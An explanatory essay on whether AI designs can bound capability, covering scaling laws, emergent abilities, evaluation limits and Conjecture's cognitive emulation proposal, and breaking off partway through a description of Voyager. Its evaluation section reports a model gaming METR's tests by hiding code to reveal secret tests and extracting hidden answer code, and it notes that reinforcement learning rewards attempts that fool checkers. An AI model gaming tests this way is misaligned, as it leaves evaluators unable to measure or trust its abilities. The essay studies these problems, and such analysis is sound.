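# AI designs meant to bound capability: alternatives to large pretrained models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

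## How frontier models are made, and why their abilities have no known upper limit

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks without help. Nearly all of them are made with the same standard recipe. A developer trains a single very large neural network to predict text, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

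The recipe works well, but nobody can confidently predict before training which tasks the finished model will manage. People can test the trained model, but tests don't establish a level of ability that it will not exceed. Several groups have therefore proposed different designs, or constraints on the usual one, that would provide a capability bound, which is a justified upper limit on what a system can do rather than a measurement of its observed performance.

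### The standard recipe, stage by stage

Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers an enormous body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in the tokens so far and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. Training lowers a single number, the cross-entropy loss:

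L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 for the right token adds 1.39 to the sum, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 1 adds 0. An algorithm computes a small change to each parameter that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

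The developer chooses the text, the size and layout of the network, and the number that training reduces, but not the skills the network learns. Those skills arise as by-products of prediction. For example, a network that has learned some arithmetic predicts the next line of a worked sum better than one that has not. Skills learned this way can become advanced. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributed the model's results on professional and academic exams mainly to pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained network and the finished product did equally well on average, and OpenAI had done no training aimed at the exams.

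A pretrained network continues documents, so developers use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to answer requests. They collect demonstrations, each a request with a good reply, and continue training on the replies with the same loss. The model learns to respond to instructions, including instructions for tasks that the demonstrations never covered. How well it generalizes to new tasks has to be tested. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reviews one experiment in which fine-tuning on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different architecture.

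Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model r, to score the preferred reply y₁ above the rejected reply y₂, by lowering −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where x is the request and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The main model then writes replies of its own, and training adjusts it to raise

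E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drift, where KL measures how far the model's probabilities π have moved from π₀, the probabilities it had before this stage, and β sets the weight of the penalty. This stage shapes tone, helpfulness and the readiness to refuse. Raters choose the reply they prefer but don't specify how the model should produce it. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, but this doesn't bound the model's abilities, because nobody knows an upper limit for the starting point either.

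The remaining stage replaces the human rater with a program and uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or software with a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, often with long written reasoning, and the checker awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. This is a pure form of end-to-end training, in which the final result adjusts the whole system and nobody specifies the steps in between. It makes the model more persistent on long problems and more skilled with tools. The model is also no longer limited to imitating people, because an attempt that no person would have thought of gets the same reward as a textbook solution, and so does an attempt that fools the checker. OpenAI's finding that exam ability comes from pretraining predates the wide use of this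 stage, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### What scaling laws predict

As developers use more compute (arithmetic operations, counted in FLOPs) to train a model, its loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The fit used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and it closely matched the final loss.

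The loss, however, is an average over all tokens, and a particular skill may matter for very few of them. Suppose a skill affects one token in 100,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The average then falls by about 0.00005, too little to notice on the curve. Conjecture, an AI company, proposed an alternative to the recipe partly because power laws don't predict particular capabilities.

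OpenAI also tried to forecast a skill directly. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the team found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in training compute, C: −E[log(pass rate)] = α · C⁻ᵏ. It registered its predictions before training ended, and most of them held up well, although GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group of problems. Nobody can estimate a pass rate that is too low to observe, so the team left out the 15 hardest problems and kept only those that every small model solved at least once in a large number of tries. The method therefore forecasts improvement only on tasks that smaller models can already sometimes do, while a capability bound has to cover tasks they never do. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict", and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a reasoning test on which earlier models had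 got worse with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The usual term for this problem comes from Wei and colleagues, who called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute and then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. The score of Google's LaMDA jumped at about 10²³ FLOPs.

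The most instructive case is a test called Word in Context. GPT-3 and another large model, Chinchilla, did no better than chance on it even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model as a remedy. Within two years, Google had trained PaLM, a model of the same general design as GPT-3, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. PaLM scored above chance, which showed that the developers' explanation was plausible but wrong.

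Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Let p be the probability that a model gets one token right, and suppose that p rises smoothly with size. If a task needs L tokens and gives credit only when all are right, the score is roughly p multiplied by itself L times. Take a five-digit answer, with one token per digit. As p goes up in equal steps through 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the expected number of wrong digits comes down in equal steps, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The share of fully correct answers goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The same steady improvement looks gradual on one measure and abrupt on the other. (The calculation treats the digits as independent, which they are not, as the paper concedes.)

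The evidence supported this explanation. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps disappeared. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

This did not settle whether abilities emerge suddenly. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat, but they pointed out that this could not be used to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, including the probability given to the right answer, and still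 found a tipping point once pretraining loss dropped below a certain value. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), treats it as an open question whether an ability that looks sudden on one measure and gradual on another should count as emergent.

The answer matters less for bounding capability than the intensity of the dispute suggests. Someone worried about a working cyberattack cares about complete success, which is what the all-or-nothing score measures. The smooth measure helps with forecasting only if someone has thought of the task in advance and measured small models on it.

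### Forecasts of particular skills since 2025

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with scale in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. Trends could also change with the experimental set-up. Scores on a test of common-sense questions moved up and down with scale in one research group's set-up but followed a predictable trend in another's, though both groups used several of the same training texts. The data come from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may remove some of the difficulty.

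Some of those techniques now exist. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens, instead of using a fixed formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional scaling curve.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of zero scores more directly, by helping small models until they answer some questions correctly. The team showed models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence their choice of words, and varied the amount of help H from zero upwards. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. The team could therefore fit scale and help together, using an S-shaped curve in β₁C + β₂H + β₃ with a floor and a ceiling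 (C is the logarithm of compute or of model size), and predict a large model's score by setting H = 0. Using models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, they predicted the score of a model with a thousand times the compute on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests in the study, the new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

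This is real progress and weakens any flat claim that nobody can foresee skills, but it falls well short of a bound. The method needs an existing test, with reference solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, so it cannot cover a skill that nobody has written a test for or a problem that nobody has solved. It gives an estimate with an error, and the true value can be higher or lower. Wei and colleagues observed that the full range of tasks a language model can be prompted to do is probably unknown.

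### Why a test gives only a lower limit

Like forecasts, tests of a finished model cannot supply an upper limit on its abilities, because a score depends on the prompt, the time allowed and the scaffold as well as the model. A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. For example, prompting models trained with around 10²³ FLOPs to write out their reasoning before answering raised their scores on mathematics word problems without any change to their parameters. Someone who tested the same models before this technique was known would have recorded lower scores.

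A model's score depends on the elicitation method, meaning how someone tries to draw out its abilities. The model's true capability is the highest score it can reach under any method a determined user might find, but testers report the highest score from only the few methods they tried. That score is a lower limit on the model's capability if the successes were genuine. The true capability can be higher by any amount, and no amount of further testing turns the reported score into an upper limit.

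That proviso became a practical problem in June 2026, when METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a "50% time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. On METR's usual agent scaffold, the model's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended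 on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The lowest figure is a little more than a working day and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with software it never wrote, although finding the hidden tests is itself a skill that matters for safety. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR regards none of the three figures as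 a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that the review did not alter its conclusions. METR's method is a sensible way to estimate what a model can probably do, but the safety judgement depended on the upper limit of the model's abilities, and METR's estimate of that limit was based on an expectation that the model would resemble its predecessors.

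### What would count as a capability bound

In the same notation, a capability bound is a claim that S(M, e) ≤ B for every e in a stated range, supported by an argument that does not rely on testing every e. For example, a pocket calculator's circuits perform only a short list of operations, so anyone who reads the design can see that no sequence of keys will make it translate French. The range matters as much as B, because a limit that holds for every prompt may fail once somebody retrains the system or connects it to new tools.

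Large networks do have some limits of this sort. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only so many steps in a row before it must produce a token, and Wei and colleagues note that a task with l sequential steps might need a depth of about l layers. In practice, this limit on the network is easy to get around in the system built with it, because a model that writes down intermediate results can spread the steps over many tokens. Fine-tuning models to do this helped with eight-digit addition in networks as small as 40 million parameters.

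Limiting what a system can do also differs from limiting what it tends to do or what others permit it to do. Training a model to refuse requests for malware changes its tendencies but leaves its programming skill in place, and a clever prompt or further training may bring that skill out. Running a model on an isolated computer or filtering its outputs restricts what it is permitted to do, and works only while the model cannot get around the barrier. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, presumably because refusals would have hidden abilities that the testers were looking for.

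The relative importance of the three kinds of limit changes over time. In June 2026, METR judged that limited capability did more than good alignment (the match between a system's aims and its developers' intentions) to keep the risk of a catastrophic loss of control low, and that alignment would matter more as models improved. On that view, much of the present reassurance depends on limits to models' abilities, and the standard recipe sets no upper limit on those abilities.

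### Where a design can set a limit

Designers have tried to limit capability in seven places. One is the reasoning method. If a system may solve problems only through the kinds of steps that people use and can read, it has no obvious way to develop superhuman skill. Another is the person the system imitates. A perfect copy of someone's behaviour performs only as well as that person, unless later training improves it. A third is the reward. A developer can reward each step that an overseer understands and approves, instead of rewarding results regardless of how the system obtained them.

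Division of labour limits capability by splitting the work among many narrow services that each perform one task, so that no single agent performs them all. Proposals for systems without goals keep the ability to predict but leave out the pursuit of outcomes, so they restrict what a system tries to do more than what other people could use it to do. A proof-based approach would need an explicit model of the system's surroundings and a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and would allow an action only if there is a proof that its outcomes are acceptable. Finally, a developer can limit a model's knowledge by keeping the material for a dangerous skill out of the training data, but then has to show that the model cannot work out the skill from what remains.

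## Cognitive emulation: systems that reason as people do

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, is a proposal to keep an AI system's ability roughly within the human range by restricting it to reasoning steps that people use and can follow. The company Conjecture introduced the idea in *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023 and published a version for prospective users, *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, that July. Between the two, Connor Leahy, Conjecture's co-founder and chief executive, explained the idea at length in podcast interviews.

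Conjecture wanted a system whose limits people could predict. It considered alignment a much harder problem and did not claim to have solved it, but hoped that bounded systems would help researchers do so.

### Emulating thought instead of neurons

Conjecture wanted to copy the steps of human thought, whatever carries them out. A child doing long division on paper and a program following the same procedure perform the same steps, although one uses neurons and the other transistors. Brain emulation, a separate proposal, would copy a particular person's brain into a computer neuron by neuron. Conjecture required that the results of each piece of emulated reasoning match what a human mind would logically produce, and that nothing unexplained happen in the background unless the system flags it.

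A brain emulation is as hard to understand as the brain it was copied from, so anyone who relies on one has to trust the copying process. A CoEm is meant to be understandable, so people could inspect the finished system itself.

Conjecture called computation that works although nobody understands why "Magic". The term covers most of modern machine learning and, as Conjecture acknowledged, much of human intuition. Developers who follow the standard approach get new abilities by adding Magic, usually through a larger network or more training. Conjecture accepted that a useful system would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and to keep track of where it is and why they need it.

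Conjecture wanted Magic to be labelled, and its model was the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler checks that a program uses memory safely. Programmers must put code that does something the compiler cannot check in a block labelled "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

### What the user would see

In a 2023 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, Leahy described a user who cannot read code and asks GPT-4 for a program. GPT-4 writes the program and, if asked, an explanation. The explanation is new text with no dependable connection to the computation that produced the program. If the user deletes the explanation and asks again, GPT-4 may give a completely different one.

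A CoEm would return the program with a record of the decisions that led to it, including the evidence and logical steps behind each one. The user could ask for the reasons behind any entry. Leahy called this a causal story, as opposed to a narrative one.

Such a record is trustworthy only if the recorded steps actually produce the output. Suppose one module writes a specification in plain English, a second module receives only that specification and writes the code, and an ordinary program runs the tests. A user who changes a line of the specification will get different code, which shows that the text was part of the process. Conjecture published no design at this level of detail in 2023, but this arrangement would have the property that Leahy described. It would also let the user correct a bad decision where it occurred instead of rewording the request and hoping for a better result.

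### The human range and the replacement test

Conjecture wanted CoEms to be as safe as people, and for the same reasons. Laws, audits and ordinary management are designed for roughly human abilities. Conjecture argued that they would fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, because nobody can ensure that its abilities stay within that range. A CoEm's abilities would stay within it, and its failures would tend to resemble familiar human ones.

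This led to a test of whether CoEms can replace the people in any scheme, such as a bank's rule that two clerks must approve a large payment, and leave it working much as before. If the scheme's behaviour changes drastically, then by Conjecture's standard the developers have built "slightly fancier unaligned AGI" rather than a CoEm.

Conjecture also wanted people to be able to point the system at almost any task. It noted that humans are already this flexible: scientists design experiments, employees do many kinds of work for pay, and speedrunners put enormous effort into lowering an arbitrary number, their time to finish a video game. Conjecture expected human-like reasoning to bring the same flexibility, and thought developers could mostly leave out the emotions, values and desires that accompany it in people.

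### Four things the design avoids

The July introduction turned these aims into constraints on construction. Conjecture listed four things that developers of a CoEm would avoid:

- Uncapped scaling. Developers would build libraries of human-level routines, supported by efficient models trained for particular jobs, instead of relying on the most intelligent model possible.
- Autonomous agents, whether alone or in swarms. A person would stay in the loop of a larger system, and that system could build a module for any human-level task.
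- Large black boxes. Developers would break human reasoning into explicit steps and give each step to the most specialised module that can handle it.
- End-to-end policies. A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. Conjecture thought gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, was a great way to learn about the world. It objected to producing a whole policy that way, because the system's goals would then come from a process that nobody understands.

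Conjecture wrote that cognitive emulation was, to its knowledge, the only AI architecture that bounds a system's capabilities. It gave an argument for this claim but published no measurements with it.

### The safety argument

Conjecture did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the conclusion needs four premises:

1. Developers understand the parts of the system, and know the location of any part they do not understand.
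2. When developers assemble a system from such parts, they can work out a limit on its ability, and that limit is near human level.
3. Society can manage actors with human-level ability.
4. The limit stays in place when people use the system.

If all four premises are true, people could use CoEms for difficult problems, including alignment research, without the risk that the system suddenly gains abilities nobody prepared for. Each premise has some support, but each also has problems that are partly evident from Conjecture's own statements.

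### Are the parts understood?

A CoEm would contain neural networks to supply something like human intuition. Spencer Greenberg, host of Clearer Thinking, pointed out that scientists often follow hunches they cannot explain, and that others can check their reasoning only when they defend the result. Leahy largely agreed. He guessed that reproducing human intuition in a clean, understandable form would take about 50 years of research, and said that large language models could supply most of that intuition in the meantime.

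Leahy's defence was that intuition contributes less than people think. Most science and engineering happens on paper, between people and inside institutions. People can keep only about seven things in short-term memory, and they have to put their intuitions into imprecise words before anyone else can use them. Their methods of coordinating therefore have to be simple, and he thought developers could write such methods down.

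This is a good argument that much of science passes through readable steps, but it doesn't show that those steps contain most of the ability. Conjecture's slogan was that a system should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A strong player can usually explain why a move works but often can't say how it came to mind. If a network proposes three moves and readable code compares them, most of the skill may be in the network, and a developer can make the system play better by training the network further, without changing the readable code.

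The analogy with Rust has a similar weakness. The label on an unsafe block shows reviewers where to look, but a mistake inside the block can still corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses. Reviewers can manage this risk because the block is usually short and readable. They can't review a labeled language model in the same way, because it consists of billions of numbers that they can't read.

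The premise is therefore realistic only in a weak form, in which developers know where the networks are but don't understand them. That would still be an improvement on a single general network, because developers could give each model a narrow job, restrict what it receives and check what it returns. But tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability. To set one, developers would need to know something about its training or size that rules out further ability.

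### Do readable steps give a bounded whole?

Leahy cited the computer in front of him as evidence that human-like steps are enough for advanced work. He did not know how all of it worked, but an unbroken chain of human reasoning explained it, and no black box had produced a part that nobody could account for. Tens of thousands of people had to communicate with each other to build it, so he could in principle learn how it worked by reading the source code, studying transistor physics and asking an engineer to go through the processor's blueprint.

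The example supports his claim that readable reasoning can achieve a lot, but it counts against the claim that the result stays at human level. No single person could design and build that computer. If a chain of ordinary human steps can produce something far beyond any individual, then checking that each step is within human ability doesn't keep the whole system within an individual's ability. It may keep the system within the abilities of a large, well-organised group, which is a much higher limit.

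Greenberg raised the related difficulty that computers are already superhuman in particular ways. IBM's Deep Blue, which its developers had largely designed by hand, beat the world chess champion in 1997. People understood how it worked, but it still played better than they did because it could examine far more positions. Leahy conceded that "no smarter than a human" was perhaps a poor way to put his goal and replaced it with "solves problems the way humans solve them". He also expected a CoEm to outperform people simply because it would not sleep or have emotional problems.

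The change of wording deals with Deep Blue, which did not play the way people do. But it also makes the bound harder to state, because people can find new ways to solve problems. Once they had a number system in which a digit's position gives its value, they could do sums that had been out of reach. A system that reasons as people do could presumably make similar improvements, and no one knows how many remain.

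Leahy did suggest one concrete ceiling. A CoEm should not be able to invent any technology that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, could not have invented. It was meant to give a user something like a thousand human-level assistants, not to make one mind a thousand times more intelligent. The goal is clear enough, but the ceiling can't be measured, since nobody can list the technologies that von Neumann could not have invented. There is also no argument that a particular arrangement of modules would stay below this ceiling.

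The July introduction makes that argument harder to make, because the larger system is supposed to build a working module for any human-level task. Developers can at least examine a fixed set of modules. If the system can add modules on request, they need a rule that separates human-level tasks from the rest, and Conjecture did not give one.

### Can society manage human-level ability?

Conjecture wrote that people have a lot of experience building beneficial and safe systems out of human-level actors. A commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* rejected this, saying that nobody seems to know how to build a corporation or an economy whose most powerful leaders behave responsibly, and that even organisations devoted to AI safety have joined the race for more capable systems. The commenter also quoted Conjecture's reason for withholding technical details, which was that most other developers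 were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Those developers are human-level actors, the commenter argued, and society is apparently failing to manage them.

Another reader replied that society is not very good at this but has improved. The reader thought that, unlike in Victorian times, food companies do not knowingly and routinely poison their products, and medicine does more good than harm. Conjecture claimed that the benefit of human-like reasoning is its familiarity, since people know roughly where it works tolerably well and how bad its failures get. It did not regard people as inherently aligned, and it expected human reasoning to break down under sufficiently strange conditions.

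The modest version is more convincing, but familiarity helps only if a CoEm resembles a person in the respects that matter for safety. Conjecture noted that laws rely on people's emotions, culture and instinct for self-preservation as well as on their limited abilities, yet it expected to leave most emotions and desires out of a CoEm. In the example of the bank with two clerks, the rule works partly because each clerk is afraid of prison and might report the other. Two CoEms with exactly the clerks' skill would have neither that fear nor the greed to steal for themselves. But a dishonest manager could defeat the purpose of having two by instructing both to approve a payment, since neither would refuse on moral grounds or call the police.

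The same commenter asked how anyone could make a machine safe in the ways people are, and for the same reasons, without first understanding those reasons. The bank example suggests this is a practical problem, because developers must decide which human traits to keep before they know which of them the surrounding institutions depend on.

### Copies and speed

Human-level ability is familiar in one body working at one pace. Software can run in many copies and at different speeds. Let n be the number of copies and s their speed relative to a person. In T years they do

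W = n · s · T

person-years of work. With 1,000 copies at ten times human speed, W is 10,000 person-years in a single year. That assumes each copy works the same share of the day as a person does. A person in full-time work puts in about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so copies that never stop would do the work of more than 40,000 full-time employees.

More copies help with work that people can divide into pieces. Higher speed also helps with work that has to happen in order. At ten times human speed, one copy would need a year to solve a problem that takes one person ten years of thought. Neither makes a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial run faster, so in fields that depend on them, total output would rise by less than one would expect from W.

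The work of oversight grows at the same rate, so most of a CoEm's records may go unread even if they are perfectly readable. Suppose a person can check a record of reasoning in a tenth of the time it would take them to do the reasoning. Checking everything the 1,000 copies produce would then take 1,000 full-time reviewers, and an inspector who visits once a year would have ten years' worth of human work to check from each copy.

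Leahy used almost the same numbers to explain why he feared advanced AI in general. In Clearer Thinking, he asked listeners to imagine telling 1,000 copies of an AI system to make as much money as possible. Each copy would be as intelligent as von Neumann, reason ten times as fast as a person, and have no emotion or mercy. He thought that 1,000 such systems were probably enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a world war. He was not talking about CoEms, but he also sets von Neumann's ability as the ceiling for a CoEm, so each copy in the scenario he fears can be as intelligent as a CoEm he considers safe.

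Leahy says the difference is agency. A CoEm would have no personality or goals, so a person would have to supply the purpose. If the design does keep goals out, 1,000 copies shouldn't form a plan of their own, but a person with a bad plan could still use them to carry it out tirelessly.

A developer could also cap the number of copies and their speed. That would work while the cap holds, but the limit would be in what people permit the system to do, not in how it reasons. A strict cap would also remove much of the benefit. One human-level system at human speed does about as much as one new employee, whereas Conjecture hoped that CoEms would vastly accelerate research on alignment. The obvious sources of that acceleration are more copies and higher speed.

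### Would the limit stay in place?

Leahy made his most damaging remark about the proposal in *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a Future of Life Institute interview published in April. He said he expected that someone could straightforwardly make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent by "changing variables", and that the safety case would then fail and people would die. He claimed safety only for a responsible user who follows the exact protocol.

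Leahy described the same weakness to Clearer Thinking two months later. He said the safety guarantees of a CoEm, or of any similarly useful system, would be brittle, and that breaking them would often make the system stronger. For example, someone could remove the bound on a CoEm by running it in a loop like AutoGPT and telling it to build nanotechnology. AutoGPT was an early scaffold that repeatedly asked GPT-4 to plan, act and look at the results. Leahy imagined a 200-page manual of things not to do with a CoEm.

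A limit that depends on correct use can still be worth having. But unlike someone who ignores the manual for a drill, someone who ignores the manual for a CoEm would get a more powerful system, which many users would want. Conjecture's February post describes CoEms as designs that limit systems to a safe range of intelligence and generality, but a footnote reflects the dependence on the user by correcting this to designs that "allow the user to limit" them.

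Leahy concluded that developers would have to keep the system secret, with security good enough to resist a national government. If it leaked, he expected someone to strip out the safety measures and everyone to die. In the April interview he proposed working closely with one or more governments to protect it, and using it to produce enormous economic value, which he would offer people in exchange for not building AGI.

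This invites the objection that outsiders can't inspect a CoEm in a vault any more than they can inspect other AI systems in a vault, so they have to accept the owner's word that it is safe. Other AI companies also present themselves as the responsible party that should hold the dangerous technology. Even without a leak, competitors might copy the new architecture and leave out the precautions once they learn that it works.

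A CoEm with no goals of its own would still be easier to secure than a black box that has them. The black box might try to get out, so its vault has to withstand attacks from the inside as well as theft from the outside, while the CoEm's vault only has to keep out thieves and careless users. This is what Conjecture meant by saying that CoEms would move the world from a risk of misalignment to a risk of misuse. But the advantage depends on the claims about the design being true, and outsiders can't check them if the design is secret.

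### Misuse and the missing details

Conjecture acknowledged the risk of misuse from the start, writing in February that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster and that the proposal would only make it possible to avoid one. Leahy said in Clearer Thinking that an aligned system would refuse a user's request to be shot in the foot and bring flowers instead, while a CoEm would take off the whole leg.

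The company also conceded that the approach would reach general AI more slowly. It compared Deep Blue, which required much specialised human work, with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger with an in some ways simpler design. Leahy said he was not completely confident that the approach would work as he described.

All of this is difficult to judge because Conjecture chose to withhold technical detail. Readers of the February post asked for a concrete research path and asked whether a CoEm could compete with end-to-end training. One thought the post was closer to a list of desirable properties than to a research agenda. In June, two anonymous critics writing as Omega (2023) noted in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that Conjecture had not answered these questions. They considered the project extremely ambitious, doubted that it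 was feasible, and suggested that Conjecture show the details to a few trusted researchers if it could not publish them.

Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and complained that it did not engage with the company's current direction. Conjecture offered to debate anyone in public, but its reply did not describe the design. Omega answered that there was little public information to engage with.

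Conjecture's reason for secrecy makes sense, because a method for building useful bounded systems could also help competitors build unbounded ones. But this implies that the useful parts of a CoEm work without the limit, which agrees with what Leahy said about changing variables. The secrecy also leaves the second premise unsupported, because only a specific design can show how understood parts add up to a bounded whole. Conjecture said more about its methods in a 2024 engineering roadmap. Leahy remained chief executive until 2026, according to the podcast Modern CTO.

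## Building from readable programs: Conjecture's engineering plan and its end

In December 2024 Conjecture published some of the engineering detail that readers had asked for. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) sets out five phases of work, from ordinary web infrastructure to cognitive emulation itself. Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, his colleague at Conjecture, wanted to put as much of a system's ability as possible into programs that people can read, and to use neural networks only for jobs that nobody knows how to program.

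### Understanding as a brake

In most engineering, people can build only about as much as they understand. Leahy and Alfour illustrated this with a former Oracle programmer's account of the company's database, which runs on millions of lines of confusing code. Anyone who changed a line had to run millions of tests, wait days for the results and work through thousands of failures. Such software is miserable to work on, but it eventually stops growing because new features become too hard to add.

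Nothing similar slows the development of neural networks, because developers can give them new abilities just by adding data and computing power. Networks are also harder to test, because nobody knows how to divide one into parts and test each separately, as Oracle's programmers can at least do with their code.

The roadmap would restore a limit on how fast a system gains abilities. If every new ability has to be added as a program that people maintain, the system can't get far ahead of its maintainers. This is the closest the roadmap comes to arguing for a capability bound, and the argument holds only if people write the programs or at least read them. A language model can write code faster than anyone can read it, so a library of such code could keep growing after its maintainers had lost track of it.

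### Tactics and CTAC

The first phase dealt with a mundane problem. Conjecture's researchers kept losing time to databases, logins and other chores, so the company built Tactics, a web platform that took care of them. A developer could write a "tactic", a small program that calls a language model, in a single line:

`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

Tactics ran the program and gave it an address through which other software could use it.

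For the second phase, Conjecture designed a programming language, CTAC (short for Cognitive Tactics), in which calls to a model are a basic operation. Leahy and Alfour saw programming language design as the existing study of how to get a computer to do what someone wants. They took inspiration from Ltac, a language for directing Coq, which is software for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Ltac's "try" command attempts a step and restores the previous state of the proof if the step fails. In most languages, a programmer would have to save and restore the whole program's state by hand.

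Commands like this would be useful when working with a language model, because its attempts often fail. Leahy and Alfour also wanted commands that apply a tactic to every file in a folder and combine the results, or that review the latest steps and pause the program until a person has checked them. Another idea, "reify", would turn the record of a piece of work into a new tactic. They also hoped to control exactly what information each call gives the model. In December 2024, CTAC was an early proof of concept and, by their account, far from complete.

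These tools make oversight easier to program, but they don't limit the model. The line about the fluffy mammal is easy to read, but it shows only the request, and the answer comes from a network whose workings nobody can read. Tactics also let developers switch between model providers, so the same line of code could end up calling a much stronger model. Restricting the information in a call limits what the model sees during that task, but doesn't remove anything it learned in pretraining.

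### Voyager, a system that writes its own skills

The third phase aimed to add many small skills while keeping the whole system manageable. Leahy and Alfour called this horizontal scaling, meaning more tasks of about the same difficulty. Their example was Voyager, a system that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and combine them into tools that let them reach better materials.

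Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built the system around GPT-4. It has three roles, which *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later paper on the same system, describes as a curriculum agent, an action agent and a critic agent. Suppose the character is standing near some coal with a pickaxe in its inventory. One round could go like this:

1. The curriculum agent receives a description of the nearby blocks and the inventory, and proposes mining coal as the next task.
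2. The action agent writes a JavaScript function for the task. The function uses Mineflayer, a library of commands for controlling a Minecraft character.
3. The game runs the function. If the code contains a mistake, the error message goes back to the model, which writes a new version.
4. The critic agent checks whether the task succeeded. If the character has no coal, the critic's explanation goes into the next attempt.
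5. When the task succeeds, Voyager stores the function in its skill library.

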